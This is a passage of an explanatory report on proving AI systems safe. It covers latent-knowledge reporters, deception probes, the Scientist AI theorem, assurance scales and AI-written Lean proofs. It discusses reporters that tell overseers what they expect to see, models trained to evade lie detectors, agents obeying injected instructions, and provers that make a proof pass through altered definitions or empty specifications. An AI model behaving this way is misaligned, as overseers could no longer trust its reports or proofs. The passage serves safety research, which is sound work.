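In the hospital, the predictor might forecast what the backup screen will show, and staff might supply the reporter's training answers by reading the screen. Training could then produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* answers from the predictor's information about the record. A *human simulator* works out what the screen will show and gives the answer a person looking at it would give.

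| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record safe, screen correct | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| Record lost, screen correct | "Lost" | "Lost" |
| Record lost, screen altered to hide it | "Lost" | "Safe" |

If the training data contain only the first two situations, both reporters fit them perfectly. If the data also include the last situation and staff can't detect the alteration, they will label the record "safe" and training will favour the human simulator.

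One proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. When the screen leaves a question open, a human simulator's answers vary less, while a direct translator's answers still depend on the facts. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A human simulator could use the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the possibilities the screen leaves open, then report it as fact. Its answers would vary but would have no connection to the record.

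The theorem the managers want would have the form

for every internal state z and question q: reporter(z, q) = what the predictor knows about q in state z

A computer can calculate the left side, but nobody has defined the right side.

### Looking for beliefs inside the network

A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. Researchers usually train it on statements labelled true or false, hoping to find where the network represents truth. Levinstein and Herrmann tested two such methods in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024), and both failed in basic ways, for example on negated statements. In their view, whether language models have beliefs is an open empirical question, but a probe that separates true sentences from false ones in a training set may have found some other property that correlates with truth there. "Most people would agree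 with this" is one such property, and a probe that tracks it is similar to a human simulator.

Some later results are better. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses in their test sets, with false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Such a probe would be useful for monitoring, but if one response in 10,000 were deceptive, only about one alarm in 100 would be genuine.

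To measure a probe's accuracy, researchers also need examples in which they already know the model was deceptive, which requires knowing what it believed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes this as a major obstacle. A model that lies on instruction may only be role-playing, and a probe that detects role-play might miss a lie the model tells for its own ends. Two papers from 2026, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, deal with role-play failures and with detectors aimed at particular kinds of deception.

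*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) presents a method for detecting knowledge that a model doesn't reveal, and shows that training can produce a model that evades it. The paper recommends using the method as one signal among several in an audit, which is sensible. But a theorem about the method's readings would not establish that a model is honest if a dishonest model could produce the same readings.

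Evans and colleagues suggest two conditions for attributing beliefs to an AI system. The beliefs should predict what the system does in situations where it acts competently, and they should correspond naturally to the computations that cause its behaviour. For instance, if a probe indicates that the agent believes a record is lost, the agent should look for a backup when someone asks for that record. These conditions are a better test than labelled sentences alone, but "correspond naturally" isn't yet a mathematical condition.

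### Replacing belief with a posterior

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, avoid having to define a network's beliefs. Their proposed "Scientist AI" assigns probabilities to statements, and they call it honest to the extent that these match a *Bayesian posterior*. This is the result of starting with a probability for every hypothesis, the *prior*, and updating on evidence. With prior P₀ and dataset D, the correct answer to "how likely is y, given x?" is

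P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

The predictor Q is trained with a score that is zero only if Q gives the same answers as P, and positive otherwise.

An honest answer in this sense can be wrong, because the data may be misleading or incomplete. But P depends only on the prior and the data, so a predictor can't meet the standard by adopting a convenient falsehood, which closes the loophole in the drug company's chatbot. The definition also changes the meaning of "honest", since Q could match P while the network's hidden layers contain deductions that never appear in its output. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows this.

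The statements in D must be *contextualised*, which means marked either as facts or as things somebody said. Only direct measurements, computation results and proven statements count as facts. "The earth is accelerating upward" would enter the data as a claim the Flat Earth Society made in 2025.

Suppose 80 per cent of the hospital's backups succeed, and the backup log says "confirmed" after every success and three-quarters of failures. The chance that the log will say "confirmed" is

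0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 95%

and if it does, the chance that a copy exists is 0.8/0.95, or 84 per cent. A model trained to imitate logs learns to write "confirmed". The Scientist AI is meant to answer the question about the log and the question about the copy separately. To train it on facts that nobody observed, the design requires it to consider "a copy exists" as a possible explanation whenever the log claims one does.

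In their paper, Bengio and colleagues write that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a network may have internal representations that it can't express as statements. The paper claims less than the aim Robert Wiblin describes in his summary of an interview with Bengio, which is to be able to query directly what the model actually believes.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

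The other main requirement is that training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people see its predictions. The predictor can forecast that publishing a price estimate will move the market, and training can penalise it if this forecast departs from the posterior. But training must not favour one of two equally accurate predictors because its forecasts lead to better sales, or even to fewer accidents.

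Bengio and colleagues express this as a symmetry. If two futures are equally likely under the prior and share the same past, swapping them must not change how training treats a predictor. In their example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the released prediction influences which way it goes. Let b(z) be the predicted probability of a step to the right from position z, minus one half. A predictor that respects the mirror symmetry between left and right must satisfy

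b(−z) = −b(z)

The predictor would have to lean right at both −3 and 3 to steer the marker towards position 5, which would violate the equation. It could still steer towards 0, because then it would lean left at 3 and right at −3. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the world has. The posterior has this kind of symmetry, but a partly trained predictor can break it by making asymmetric errors, so the paper also needs a theorem about imperfect predictors.

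### The theorem

The designers choose a harmful event H. Before releasing a prediction, a *guardrail* uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the *log-odds* of H, compared with giving no answer. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). If the estimated increase reaches a set limit, the guardrail withholds the prediction.

A predictor counts as *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail for a whole deployment would, according to the posterior P, raise the log-odds of H by more than another limit, A. If H would have a 1 in 10,000 chance with no predictions, A = 0.7 allows that chance to rise to about 2 in 10,000.

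The paper's Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

The terms refer to *loss bands*, groups of predictors with nearly the same training score:

- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the network's weights are random;
- C limits how many times larger training can make that share within any band.

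Within each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is also at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1, which doesn't rule out any probability.

Almost everything therefore depends on whether C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute either directly in practice. They argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm to 100 users requires it to miss 100 dangerous replies to each. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

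The paper presents this only as an illustration, and the independence assumption is doubtful because all of a network's answers come from the same weights. If a single fault caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be 1 in 100. For example, the predictor might ignore whether the system releases a prediction. It would then estimate the same risk with and without the release, and a guardrail with a limit above zero would never withhold anything. This fault would worsen the predictor's score, because training is supposed to test these risk estimates. But R is the worst share in any band, including bands with poor scores. Whether such a predictor is dangerous would depend on what it releases.

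The argument for a small C is that training has no direct signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. An appendix makes both arguments more precise with a bound for each band:

dangerous share after training ≤ exp(K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ)

Here N is the number of error patterns that could cause H, and K₀ measures how much the random starting weights favour those patterns. K measures how far features visible to training, such as gradients, could single out dangerous predictors, and d is the number of ways predictors in the band can differ. Ψ measures how quickly dangerous patterns become rarer as d grows. Since d may be extremely large, the last term could outweigh the rest. But Ψ could be close to zero if training barely penalises harmful errors.

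### What the theorem takes for granted

| What the safety argument needs | Support in the paper |
| --- | --- |
| Software that marks each statement as a fact or a claim | Requirements, but no algorithm |
| Factual questions that keep their meaning outside science | An informal argument and suggested tests |
| A small R | A geometric argument, not established for any specific harm |
| A small C | An argument from the lack of a training signal |
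| A guardrail that would be adequate with the exact posterior | An assumption to check for each deployment |

The last condition doesn't follow from the limit on individual predictions. If 1,000 releases each raise the log-odds of H by 0.01 and the increases add up, a risk of one in a million becomes about 1 in 46. A weaker result doesn't assume that C and R are small. It requires the last condition and accuracy, but shows only that the system becomes safe as the predictor approaches the posterior.

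The theorem defines safety relative to the posterior rather than the truth. If nothing in the data shows that two drugs are deadly together, the combination may count as safe under the posterior, and therefore under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues also exclude honest mistakes that aren't coordinated, deliberate misuse, a dataset or prior engineered to cause harm, and interactions between several predictors. They leave the choice of H to people, and remark that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation would arguably already solve the alignment problem. An imperfect H can be acceptable in the guardrail because training doesn't optimise against H.

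*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a response to the wider research programme, objects that the programme doesn't address the consequences of success and would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. It also questions whether an AI could predict the world without modelling itself. The 2026 paper largely answers the second objection, since its predictor models the effects of its own released predictions.

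The objection about success is harder to answer. A program could repeatedly ask an excellent predictor which action is most likely to achieve some goal, then carry out that action. The predictor would be honest throughout, but the whole system would pursue the goal. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover agents built this way. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the programme, Bengio says he is more convinced than ever that completely trustworthy machines are possible, but the theorem supports a much narrower claim.

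### Applying it to a real network

Engineers could use existing methods to prove part of the training requirement, namely that two training runs with the same data and random seed produce the same weights, whatever happened after earlier predictions were released. This is a hyperproperty of the training code. The proof wouldn't rule out a reward for consequences that the predictor merely forecasts, so reviewers would also have to examine the training score. The proof also wouldn't cover decisions by the company's managers. If they trained five predictors and kept the one that customers liked best, they would be selecting for consequences outside the code.

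Researchers could test the honesty claim in a small artificial world. With 20 yes-or-no facts there are about a million possible worlds, so a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. They could generate reports from sources that often lie, train a predictor on them, and compare its answers with the exact posterior. If it repeated what the sources usually said, it wouldn't be interpreting questions about the facts the way the theorem requires. For larger systems, Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing answers about a fact with answers about what someone said, and checking that rewording a question doesn't change the answer.

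Researchers could also estimate C and R in the same small world. They could define a harmful event, count the dangerous predictors in each loss band before and after training, and check whether the predictors' errors have a common cause. This would be much harder for a large network, because random weights almost never produce a predictor accurate enough to fall into the lowest-loss bands. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics. They also point out that finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

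Even good results wouldn't extend the theorem to the hospital's present agent, because the design calls for a predictor trained from scratch on contextualised data, not one adapted from an existing language model. The hospital could use such a predictor as a guardrail for its agent, but the theorem would cover only the predictor. The safety of the combination would need a separate argument.

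## How proposed rankings grade the strength of a guarantee

Several groups have proposed scales for comparing claims that could all be called "guarantees" but differ in strength. For example, the theorem about the Scientist AI limits a probability using two numbers that nobody can compute, while a proof about a sandbox covers every action a model might choose.

### Three scales for one guarantee

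Dalrymple and colleagues, who want developers to prove AI systems safe relative to a world model, use separate scales to rank approaches to the world model (W), the specification (S) and the verifier (V). Each scale orders approaches by how much safety they would provide if implemented successfully.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
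| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The impressions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, compared with human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties | Tests that fill a template at random |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic in which trained networks stand for some concepts | Automatic search for inputs that cause failures |
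| 5 | None, because the claim holds in all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all audited by people | A search that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Internal search that would eventually cover every input |
| 8 | | | Internal search with a known limit on what it has missed so far |
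| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | A sound bound with a proof that people can read |

At W0, the developer relies on unwritten assumptions instead of a world model. A W5 claim needs no world model because it is true whatever the world is like. One system can combine several levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest W5 for a system's sensors and a weaker level for its dealings with people.

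The specification scale combines exactness and breadth in one ranking, even though the two can conflict. The rules at S3 are more exact than the judges at S1, but they cover only what someone wrote down, whereas the judges can object to a danger nobody anticipated. S7 ranks highest because of what it would provide, but nobody knows how to write such a specification, and if the argument from open texture is right, nobody ever will.

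Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at V8 or above, but their definition of guaranteed safe AI also accepts V6 and V7, where an estimate becomes accurate only with unlimited computation. They consider V9 enough for a formal proof because the program that checks the proof may have only a few hundred lines, which people can read. Missing V10 therefore does little to weaken the Signal proofs, which have more than six million lines.

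A V9 grade assumes that the verifier is sound. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that soundness is itself a claim about everything the verifier will ever accept, so testing can't prove it.

### For every input, on average, or eventually

The upper half of the verifier scale depends on the logical form of the guarantee. Let r(x) be the probability that a system violates its specification on input x. From strongest to weakest, the main forms are:

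- for all inputs: r(x) = 0 for every x in X;
- with probability at least 1 − p: r(x) ≤ p for every x in X;
- on average: the mean of r(x) over a stated distribution of inputs is at most p;
- in the limit: an estimate of that mean approaches the true value as computing time grows without end.

A limit on the failure rate for every input implies the same limit on the average, but not the other way round. An agent with an average failure rate of 0.1 per cent might always fail on one kind of request that makes up one in 1,000 requests, and never fail on the others. An attacker who discovers that kind can make the agent fail every time.

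*Containment Verification* uses a similar ranking. A guarantee is *empirical* if it covers only the inputs tested, *distributional* if it covers a stated distribution, and *universal* if it covers every action the interface allows. The paper rates red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and ordinary sandboxes as empirical, and training from human feedback as distributional when its assumptions hold. The rating for training seems generous, because training doesn't by itself produce a bound.

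A form that ranks higher can still be less informative. For example, a script might delete every record when a request contains one particular 64-bit number. Testing random numbers would eventually cover them all, so the method counts as V6, but at a million tries a second, the chance of finding the right number within a year is about 1 in 580,000. A V5 tool that examines the code as it runs could detect the comparison with that number and try it within seconds. V7 avoids the problem by combining the two methods.

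A proof about the wrong distribution can mislead in a similar way. Suppose one request in a million last year contained hidden instructions from an attacker, and the agent always obeyed them but otherwise made no mistakes. Engineers could prove that its average failure rate on last year's distribution was at most one in a million, which is a V9 result. If one request in 1,000 contains such instructions next year, the failure rate will be 1,000 times the proven bound. A red-teamer would have found the fault by sending one such message.

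### What older industries grade

Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. They measure the rigour of the evaluation and balance it against cost. At EAL1, evaluators test the product against its specification and read its manuals, which they can do without the developer's help. EAL4 is the highest level likely to be affordable for an existing product line. EAL6 adds a formal model of some security policies, and EAL7 adds a formal presentation of the high-level design.

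Formal methods supplement testing at these levels rather than replace it. Evaluators must confirm all of the developer's test results at EAL7, but only a sample at lower levels. EAL7 doesn't require a proof about the code itself, so the 2009 proof of seL4 goes further in that respect. According to the standard, EAL7 is currently practical only for products with narrow security functions that suit formal analysis.

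Each product's developer also has a *security target*, a document that states what the product is supposed to do. TechTarget's *Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL)* (2014) warns that a higher level doesn't mean more security, because these targets differ. A product at EAL6 whose target covers only its password screen could be easier to attack than a product at EAL4 with a broader target.

Engineers use *safety integrity levels* to set a tolerated rate of failure for equipment such as the shutdown systems in chemical plants. According to Engineers Ireland's *safety integrity levels an overview of system design risk analysis*, a system that runs continuously may have between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour at level 1, and between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ at level 4. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives 10⁻⁹ as the lowest rate anyone can claim for such a system.

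Testing alone can't establish rates this low, since 95 per cent confidence in a rate below 10⁻⁸ an hour would require about 34,000 years of testing without a failure. The rate is also an awkward measure for software, which doesn't wear out. The IEC, which publishes the underlying standard, says it introduced the levels because of *systematic failures*, such as software errors and incorrect specifications (IEC 2022). A program with an incorrect specification makes the same mistake every time the same situation arises, so its failure rate depends on how often it meets that situation.

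DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires more rigour when a failure would have worse consequences. A supplement called DO-333 lets manufacturers submit formal proofs in place of some tests, though they must still do some testing on the real hardware. A proof is therefore one accepted form of evidence rather than a grade of its own. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that no comparable standard exists for the most advanced AI systems, so developers decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

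### Rankings for AI since 2025

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which measure how much confidence an outside audit deserves. An AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks, costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. It can't detect deliberate concealment. AAL-4 would involve continuous monitoring designed to catch even a company trying to deceive its auditors, but nobody can do this yet. Auditors could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high level doesn't necessarily reflect well on the company.

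*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) ranks methods for checking agents, from simulation at V1 to theorem proving at V5. Its labels have different meanings from those used by Dalrymple and colleagues. V4 here is a mathematical proof that holds within stated bounds, but on their scale it is a form of automated red-teaming.

The word "verified" causes similar confusion. *R-BED* (2026) grades a safeguard as present, designed, observed or verified (L0 to L3). "Observed" means that measurements met thresholds fixed in advance, and "verified" means that an independent party has checked the evidence, which need not include a proof. A company that measures its own safeguard can reach only L2, so a sandbox with a correct proof but no outside reviewer couldn't count as verified.

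### Placing five claims

Dalrymple and colleagues apply their scales to whole research programmes rather than to single results. Here is one way to apply their definitions to five particular claims:

| Claim | World model | Specification | Verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A verified sandbox permits connections to one address only | W5 | S3 | V9 |
| A robustness certificate shows that an image keeps its label under changes of up to 2/255 | W5 | S3 | V9 |
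| On one stated prompt, a trained classifier rejects a model's response with probability at most 0.30 | W5 | S4 | V9 |
| A hospital loses both copies of its database within 30 days with probability at most 0.033% | W3 | S3 | V10 |
| A three-week red-team exercise found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | W0 | S1 | V1 or V2 |

The red-team result is adapted from Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-1 conclusion. The hospital bound reaches V10 because its certificate is three scores and a few lines of arithmetic, but it is at W3 only if experts have audited the model. The bound of 0.30 gets V9 despite leaving a lot of room for failure, because the verifier scale doesn't measure the size of the bound. Dalrymple and colleagues address size separately, by requiring the result to fall within a permitted range.

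The claims at W5 get the top grade only because they don't mention the world. To conclude from the sandbox proof that no patient data leave the building, the managers would need assumptions about the machine and its cables, and the claim would drop to W3 or lower. The robustness certificate drops to W0 if a carmaker uses it to predict how well a car will recognise tomorrow's road signs, because no model connects photographs of those signs with the verified ones.

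### Why the order is only partial

With three scales, one guarantee clearly outranks another only if it is at least as high on all of them:

(w, s, v) ≥ (w′, s′, v′) when w ≥ w′, s ≥ s′ and v ≥ v′

The sandbox claim is at (5, 3, 9) and the hospital claim is at (3, 3, 10), so neither outranks the other. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) reaches a similar result with separate scales for internal and external validity. Evidence for traditional AI systems is typically at level 3 internally and level 2 externally, while evidence for generative systems is often at level 2 internally and level 3 externally.

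A high grade on one scale doesn't make up for a low grade on another. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that evidence about a model's predictions doesn't establish what happens when a system uses those predictions to make decisions.

A claim that ranks higher on every scale may still be less useful. The sandbox proof outranks the red-team result on all three scales, but it doesn't show whether the system would help someone who asks for a cyberattack. A company worried about that should prefer the three weeks of red-teaming.

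The hospital's managers face the same choice if they can afford only one safeguard. Suppose a proof would prevent every data leak, while a rough test of discharge letters would catch half of the dangerous ones. If the two kinds of incident are equally bad, the better choice depends on which is more common:

| Safeguard | Incidents per century if leaks are common (10 leaks, 1 dangerous letter) | Incidents per century if dangerous letters are common (1 leak, 10 dangerous letters) |
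| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 11 | 11 |
| Proof against leaks | 1 | 10 |
| Test of letters | 10.5 | 6 |

The proof and the test have the same grades in both columns, so no ranking based only on those grades can give the right choice in both.

A specification can also be narrower than its grade suggests. *Containment Verification* reports an experiment in which an AI model with access to an agent's source code wrote a specification from a template. The template had no field for one of the agent's important actions, and the model left the nearest equivalent field empty. The safety condition then applied to an empty list, which made it trivially true. The specification passed three automatic quality checks, and the verifier accepted the proof. This would still be a V9 result, even though the proof did not restrict that action.

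Some schemes combine several grades into one anyway. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) rates each stage of a system's life from 1 to 4 and gives the whole system the lowest of these ratings. This prevents good ratings from hiding a bad one, but a system with ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 2 gets the same overall grade as one with 2 throughout. Taking the lowest rating also only works if every stage uses the same four grades. It wouldn't work for a guarantee at W3, S3 and V9, because a 3 for the world model and a 3 for the specification measure different things.

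## Whether AI systems can write the missing specifications

AI systems can now write many of the proofs that the top grades for a verifier require. Researchers disagree about how much this helps, because a claim can lack a proof or a specification. If the hospital has few theorems about its agent only because proofs used to take years, machine proving will steadily add more. If nobody can define words such as "harm", machine proving will mostly add theorems about sandboxes and cryptographic code, which people could already state.

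### From years to weeks

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof about the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, a panel of 12 referees would say only that it was 99 per cent sure the proof was correct. Hales decided to have a computer check the proof, and the checking took from January 2003 to August 2014, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*.

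In 2026 AI systems finished much larger jobs in weeks. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena Project blog, reports that OpenAI's model Sol wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks to verify an answer to a question of Paul Erdős. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, has 2.3 million lines and took nine years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude formalised the theorem in 11 days, largely by itself. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes how agents from the company Axiom translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry.

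| Result | Finished in 2026 | Lines of Lean | Where the statements came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer to Erdős's question | June | 1.2 million | Erdős |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | August | 13 million | Fermat, around 1637 |
| Stacks Project | November | About 16 million | Mathematicians, since 2005 |
| Riemann hypothesis | November | 17.4 million | Riemann, in 1859 |

In every row, the AI system started from mathematics that people had already stated precisely. Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem himself, compiled Claude's code. He thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

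### The one line that people had to trust

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Its formal statement was already in Mathlib, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported. In ordinary notation it comes to this:

for every complex number s: if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

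Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because ζ is zero at all of them. ζ has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one, and the condition s ≠ 1 excludes that point.

Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean": whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared that Alpöge's proof met all four criteria. According to their joint statement, reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), they put Mathlib's version of the theorem statement in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved that version. Several independent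 checkers, including Breitner's con-leche, accepted the proof.

Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files and found no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions on 25 November. The shorter one has about 76,000 lines, less than a 200th of the original, so line counts are a poor measure of how hard a proof is.

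Alpöge says the proof uses methods he doesn't fully understand. Michael Rubinstein's 265-page explanation of it was still incomplete in late November. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute calls the announcement historic and expects that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It offers $1 million for a solution, but its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance. The institute's president says it hasn't decided what to do, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

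People can be confident in a proof that nobody fully understands because they understand the statement it proves. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* discusses one such proof. James Maynard of Oxford put the chance that it was correct at 98 or 99 per cent on the day it was announced. In a news report quoted there, he added that one has to make sure a Lean check "is proving the thing that you want it to be proving".

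### Whether translations keep their meaning

In 2022, Wu and colleagues had a language model translate 150 competition problems into formal statements, and about a quarter of the translations were perfect. Models have improved greatly since then, but the improvement is hard to measure because the reference translations also contain errors.

In 2025, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh tested AI systems on miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems. Each system had to read a problem in English, formalise it and prove it. Published success rates were 97 per cent for formalising and 69 per cent for proving, which would give 67 per cent overall if the two were independent. The best system managed about 36 per cent. The researchers traced much of the difference to the problem set, where the English and formal versions of more than half the problems didn't match. After they corrected these problems,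 the best result was 70 per cent.

A faithful translation can also fail if the source text misstates the intended problem. In November 2025, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved a statement listed as Erdős problem 124. Mathematicians soon pointed out that the listed version was easier to prove than the conjecture Erdős and his co-authors had published in 1996.

Mathematicians can catch such mistakes quickly when the terms already have agreed definitions. In July 2026, Buzzard received a 1,076-line Lean file presented as answering a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. He needed less than five minutes to confirm that the file compiled and that its theorem used only Mathlib's concepts and matched the claimed result. No library contains agreed definitions of "harm" or "belief", so a reader of an AI-written safety theorem would first have to study every definition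 it used.

Software is an intermediate case. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) report on verifying eight pieces of cryptographic code and call specification design "a central engineering activity". Where a library already contained the right mathematical concept, they could state that the program computed it. Otherwise they wrote a specification by hand. AI provers handled routine steps well, but people still had to design the specifications, find the facts that stay true throughout a loop, and choose what to assume about outside components. Klaus et al. had only two completed AI proofs to draw on, and they expect the division of labour between people and AI to change.

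AlphaProof Code, the much larger project on Signal's encryption, also relied on people to approve the specifications. The journalist Cade Metz describes start-ups that hope to verify the world's software in hours or days and points out that someone must first specify how each program should behave.

### Proving an altered claim

An AI system that can't prove a claim may be able to prove something that looks like it. In May 2026, the company Logical Intelligence told Buzzard that it had formalised the answer to Erdős's question. When he read the theorem, he found that it derived the answer from the assumption that a deep result in number theory is true. This was a legitimate partial result, since the theorem's statement included the assumption. If the file had instead declared the deep result as an axiom, the theorem would have looked complete, and a reader would have had to list its axioms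 to find the gap.

Altered definitions are harder to find. Suppose the hospital wants a proof that its agent deletes no patient record, and the AI system that writes the proof can also edit the definitions. It could define a record as a file whose name ends in ".rec", although the hospital's files all end in ".dat". The theorem would be true, with its wording unchanged and no unusual axioms. An AI system can do this without trying to cheat. In the *Containment Verification* experiment, an AI-written specification restricted nothing because the template had no field for an important action.

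Trail of Bits used a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 to display its bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with the blue ticks that normally mark a correct proof.

Tools can prevent many of these substitutions. Jason Rute (2025) proposed an officially supported checker that would also track which axioms a proof uses. SafeVerify, which is listed in Lean's package index, takes two compiled files and checks whether the second proves the theorems stated in the first. As with comparator, a person has to write the statement. If an AI system writes both files, the check shows only that the system's proof matches its own statement.

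### How to test a specification

A function in Klaus and colleagues' project decides how far a cryptographic protocol shrinks its data in each round. Aleph, an AI prover, proved two theorems about it:

result ≤ m

result ≤ d

where m is the largest permitted step and d is the distance to the final size. One way to test this specification is to try it on a program that is obviously bad. A function that always returns zero satisfies both inequalities, but the protocol would then never shrink anything. The theorems are useful, because exceeding either limit would be an error, but they don't fully describe what the function should do.

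Another test of a specification is to try to prove something that should follow from it. If the function is right, the data should eventually reach their final size. Two upper limits don't guarantee this, so attempting the proof would show that the specification also needs a lower limit.

Engineers could repair it by requiring

result = min(m, d, e)

where e is the distance to the point at which the next input arrives. If m = 4, d = 15 and e = 8, the result must be 4, so zero no longer passes. But this formula is almost a copy of the code. If the programmer had forgotten about e, someone who derived the specification from the code would probably forget it too. It would be better if someone else wrote a version from the protocol's description without seeing the code. An AI prover could then try to prove that the two versions agree, and any input on which they differ would show the engineers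 exactly what to discuss.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis had passed tests like these. Loeffler and Stoll's project used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem about prime numbers, and that proof would probably have failed if the basic definitions were wrong. Sutherland also checked whether Alpöge's proof could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Guy Robin found an equivalent statement in 1984 that is about sums of divisors and doesn't mention ζ, so comparing the two would probably expose a mistake in the definition of ζ.

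People also make mistakes when they write specifications, as the dispute over Cryspen's verified code showed. These tests work equally well on human-written and AI-written specifications, but each can find only mistakes that some test case, consequence or rival version reveals.

### Testing definitions of honesty and harm

The same tests can expose bad alignment definitions. Researchers could ask an AI system to prove that, under Sahbane and colleagues' definition of belief, anyone who has just observed a fact believes it. The signaller that always defends is a counterexample, and once the system found it, researchers would know the definition needed work.

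Harm is hard to specify because it is hard to decide which answers a definition should give. The value of ζ(2) is settled, but Richens et al. and Beckers et al. disagree about whether Alice harms Bob by keeping a golf club that would have scared off his robber. An AI system can show that two definitions give different answers about Alice, but it can't prove which definition is correct. Several systems might also agree on a definition only because they learned from the same texts.

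A definition also has to apply to the system in question. A 2025 Lean formalisation of utility theory includes definitions labelled as alignment properties. The theory's central theorem is that an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy certain conditions chooses as if it were maximising the average of some utility function. Checking the proof by machine removes doubt about the algebra and gives other researchers exact definitions to build on. But the definitions apply to a preference relation, so, as with the theorems about corrigibility, engineers would still have to show that a trained network has such preferences. Calling a property "aligned" doesn't show this, and the name doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid.

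Automated research can proceed without formal definitions if experiments can score its results. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues took this approach to alignment research in August 2026. For example, an agent can propose a training method, and an experiment can measure how often the trained model misbehaves on a set of tasks. This can lead to safer models even if nobody can define misbehaviour in general. But the result is evidence about the models and tasks tested, and optimising for the score can make it a worse measure of misbehaviour, as Goodhart's law warns.

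### What would count as success

Optimists can accept most of this and still expect AI to help with definitions. Testing a definition by proving its consequences used to take months, so researchers could try very few. If a proof takes an hour, they can have AI systems propose hundreds of definitions, look for flaws in them and discard the ones that fail.

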